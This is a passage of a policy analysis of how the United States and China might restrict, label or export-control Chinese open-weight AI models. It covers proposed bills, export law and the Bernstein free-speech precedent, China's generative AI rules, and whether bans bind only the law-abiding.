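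The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered a milder step, an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. An advisory would not be binding, but insurers and corporate lawyers might take notice of it.

Hess (2026) reports in *US still pinning down AI approach* that by late August 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite an outcry from Nvidia and other technology companies. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which led the campaign against restrictions, argued that open models help start-ups compete. Nvidia also has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run these models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban on open models as such but went too far by winning them an exemption from the government's pre-release review.

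In November, officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Reuters described this as a way to "name and shame" companies without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure has an advantage over most of the other ideas because it applies to the company using the model, even if the company runs a private copy. But it would depend on companies being honest, and a bare label wouldn't tell customers much. A model that summarises support calls carries different risks from one that can issue refunds, even if both are Qwen. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, also uses Qwen and says it has "substantially retrained" it.

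None of this had led to a restriction by 20 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers found to have stolen American technology through distillation, but it had not done so. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### Bills in Congress

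Senator Josh Hawley introduced the most sweeping bill in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and its broad wording might have made it a crime to download DeepSeek. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, would only keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for uses such as research. The House committees' recommendations are much closer to the second bill.

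PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* describes another bill, Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The act would punish foreign companies that fraudulently extract abilities from American models. It could deter future copying but would not affect models that people have already downloaded. The bill that The Star reported in September would promote American open models, the opposite approach from a ban.

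### Why export law fits closed models better

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They suit a closed model because one company holds the weights and can refuse to send them. The government can also order that company to limit its service, as the Trump administration did when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model.

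American export regulations also exclude most published software and information. Something is published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. A developer might therefore need an export licence to send its weights privately to one customer in China, but not to post them online where anyone in China can download them. A model whose terms of use limit redistribution might fall outside the exclusion.

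The Biden administration followed the same principle in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, the first American export rule to cover model weights. The rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights, because officials judged that the benefits of open models then outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since restricting a model achieves little when people can download a better one. Every improvement in Chinese open-weight models would therefore have reduced the number of American models the rule covered. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

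The Commerce Department could change the exclusion for published material, as it has partly done for encryption software, but it might then face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The main precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s and sued after the government told him that he needed an export licence to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled in his favour. It reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so requiring permission to publish it restrained speech in advance, without the safeguards that the Constitution demands.

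The ruling is weaker support for open weights than its fame suggests. The court withdrew it to hear the case again with more judges, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the larger panel never decided the question. The original judges had also stressed that they were not treating all software as expression. A person can read source code and learn how it works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Supporters of open weights can answer that researchers do study weights and publish altered ones to communicate their results, though opponents can reply that most people download weights to use them. A court might well accept both points and allow a narrow restriction on a model shown to be dangerous, while rejecting a general licensing system.

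The First Amendment question also depends on the type of restriction. The government can choose not to buy Chinese models without limiting anyone's speech. A ban on using a model to control a power station regulates conduct. An order forbidding Hugging Face to distribute a file comes much closer to the *Bernstein* case. Moonshot probably couldn't claim First Amendment rights because it is a foreign company operating abroad, but an American who wanted to publish a modified copy of K3 could.

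Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right points in the supply chain. Computing power is an obvious one. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports new rules from November that restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. Without such rules, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it isn't allowed to buy. These controls may delay new Chinese models, but they don't affect copies of models that are already published.

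### China's rules on open release

China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer services generating text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawfully obtained training data, keep forbidden political content out of the output, and deal with illegal content when they find it. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

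Someone who only publishes weights therefore has fewer duties than someone who runs a chatbot.

| Activity | Main duties under China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|
| Running a model privately | None specific to generative AI |
| Publishing weights without a public service | No separate licence or pre-release test for the weights |
| Offering a public chatbot in mainland China | Content controls, labels and usually an assessment and filing |
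| Building a public chatbot on someone else's model | The same |

In practice the rules still affect published weights. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek run chatbots in China, so they train their models to satisfy the censors, and some of the effects of that training remain in the weights they publish. Under official technical guidance from 2024, companies that build a service on another developer's model should also use one on file with the authorities. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its weights therefore has a reason to file the model even if it doesn't run a chatbot itself.

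Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. That month, a national standards committee also published a new version of its voluntary AI safety framework, which warns that faults in an open model can spread to everything built on it and that criminals can retrain such models. An amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but does not require a model to pass any test before its developer publishes the weights.

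China's government also promotes open release. The House committees quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If Beijing does limit foreign access to its best models, that would partly satisfy American officials who worry about hacking. It would also show companies that rely on those models how dependent they are.

### Do bans bind only the law-abiding?

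The usual objection to a ban is that criminals will ignore it. MacCarthy quotes the technology reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun bans, yet governments still outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images with some success. Anyone who wants a banned model has to find the weights on a site such as Hugging Face or use a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. A ban would push the model onto the dark web, where most people wouldn't look for it.

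A law restricting published models can be useful without stopping everyone, but whether it stops a particular person depends on their money, skill and where they live.

| User | American ban on hosts and clouds | The same ban in America and China |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American company | Stops using the model | No further change |
| Casual misuser | Loses the easiest sources | Has fewer foreign sites to try |
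| Well-funded criminal group | Rents chips abroad or buys its own | Has fewer places to rent |
| Foreign government | Keeps its copy | Keeps its copy |

A ban would thus work better against business dependence and casual misuse than against the groups most able to carry out a large attack. Peng's argument is stronger for small models, which don't need a cloud, than for models the size of K3.

MacCarthy's comparisons also have limits. Websites can find known abuse images by checking each file's digital fingerprint against a list. The same method would catch exact copies of a banned model, but fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. To find fine-tuned copies of a model family as widely adapted as Qwen, a site would need to test suspicious files or trace their origins. A gun ban also has more time to work because each new gun has to be manufactured, whereas one hidden copy of a model can be duplicated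 any number of times.

Restrictions would work better if officials acted quickly. If they acted during the 11 days between K3's launch as a service and the release of its weights, American sites could refuse to host them from the start. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to assess advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of their release. That is enough time to run some standard tests, but hardly enough to fine-tune a model and find out the worst it can do.

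A ban would mainly burden people who obey the law, including security staff and researchers who work with open weights. A ban limited to models that had failed a published test, with access for vetted researchers, would be much less burdensome than a ban on every model from China. It would also be fairer, because an American model with the same abilities would face the same rule.

MacCarthy accepts that a ban can't easily reach computers and companies outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes cooperation with China to close the gap. The two governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He thinks they could also cooperate on AI if the shared interest were clear, narrow and technical, such as preventing biological attacks. In September, Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Trump and Xi Jinping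 were due to discuss AI safety. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

China could do far more before a model's release than after it. It can tell Moonshot to hold back a model's weights, which the United States cannot do, and it has a reason to, because hackers could use a dangerous model against Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. But China would have to slow down an industry it is trying to promote abroad, and would be unlikely to do that while the United States exempted its own open models. After release, a joint ban by the two countries, which have most of the world's AI computing power, could still remove the model from their main sites and clouds. Someone who already had K3 could keep the file, but would have more trouble finding 18 chips to run it on.
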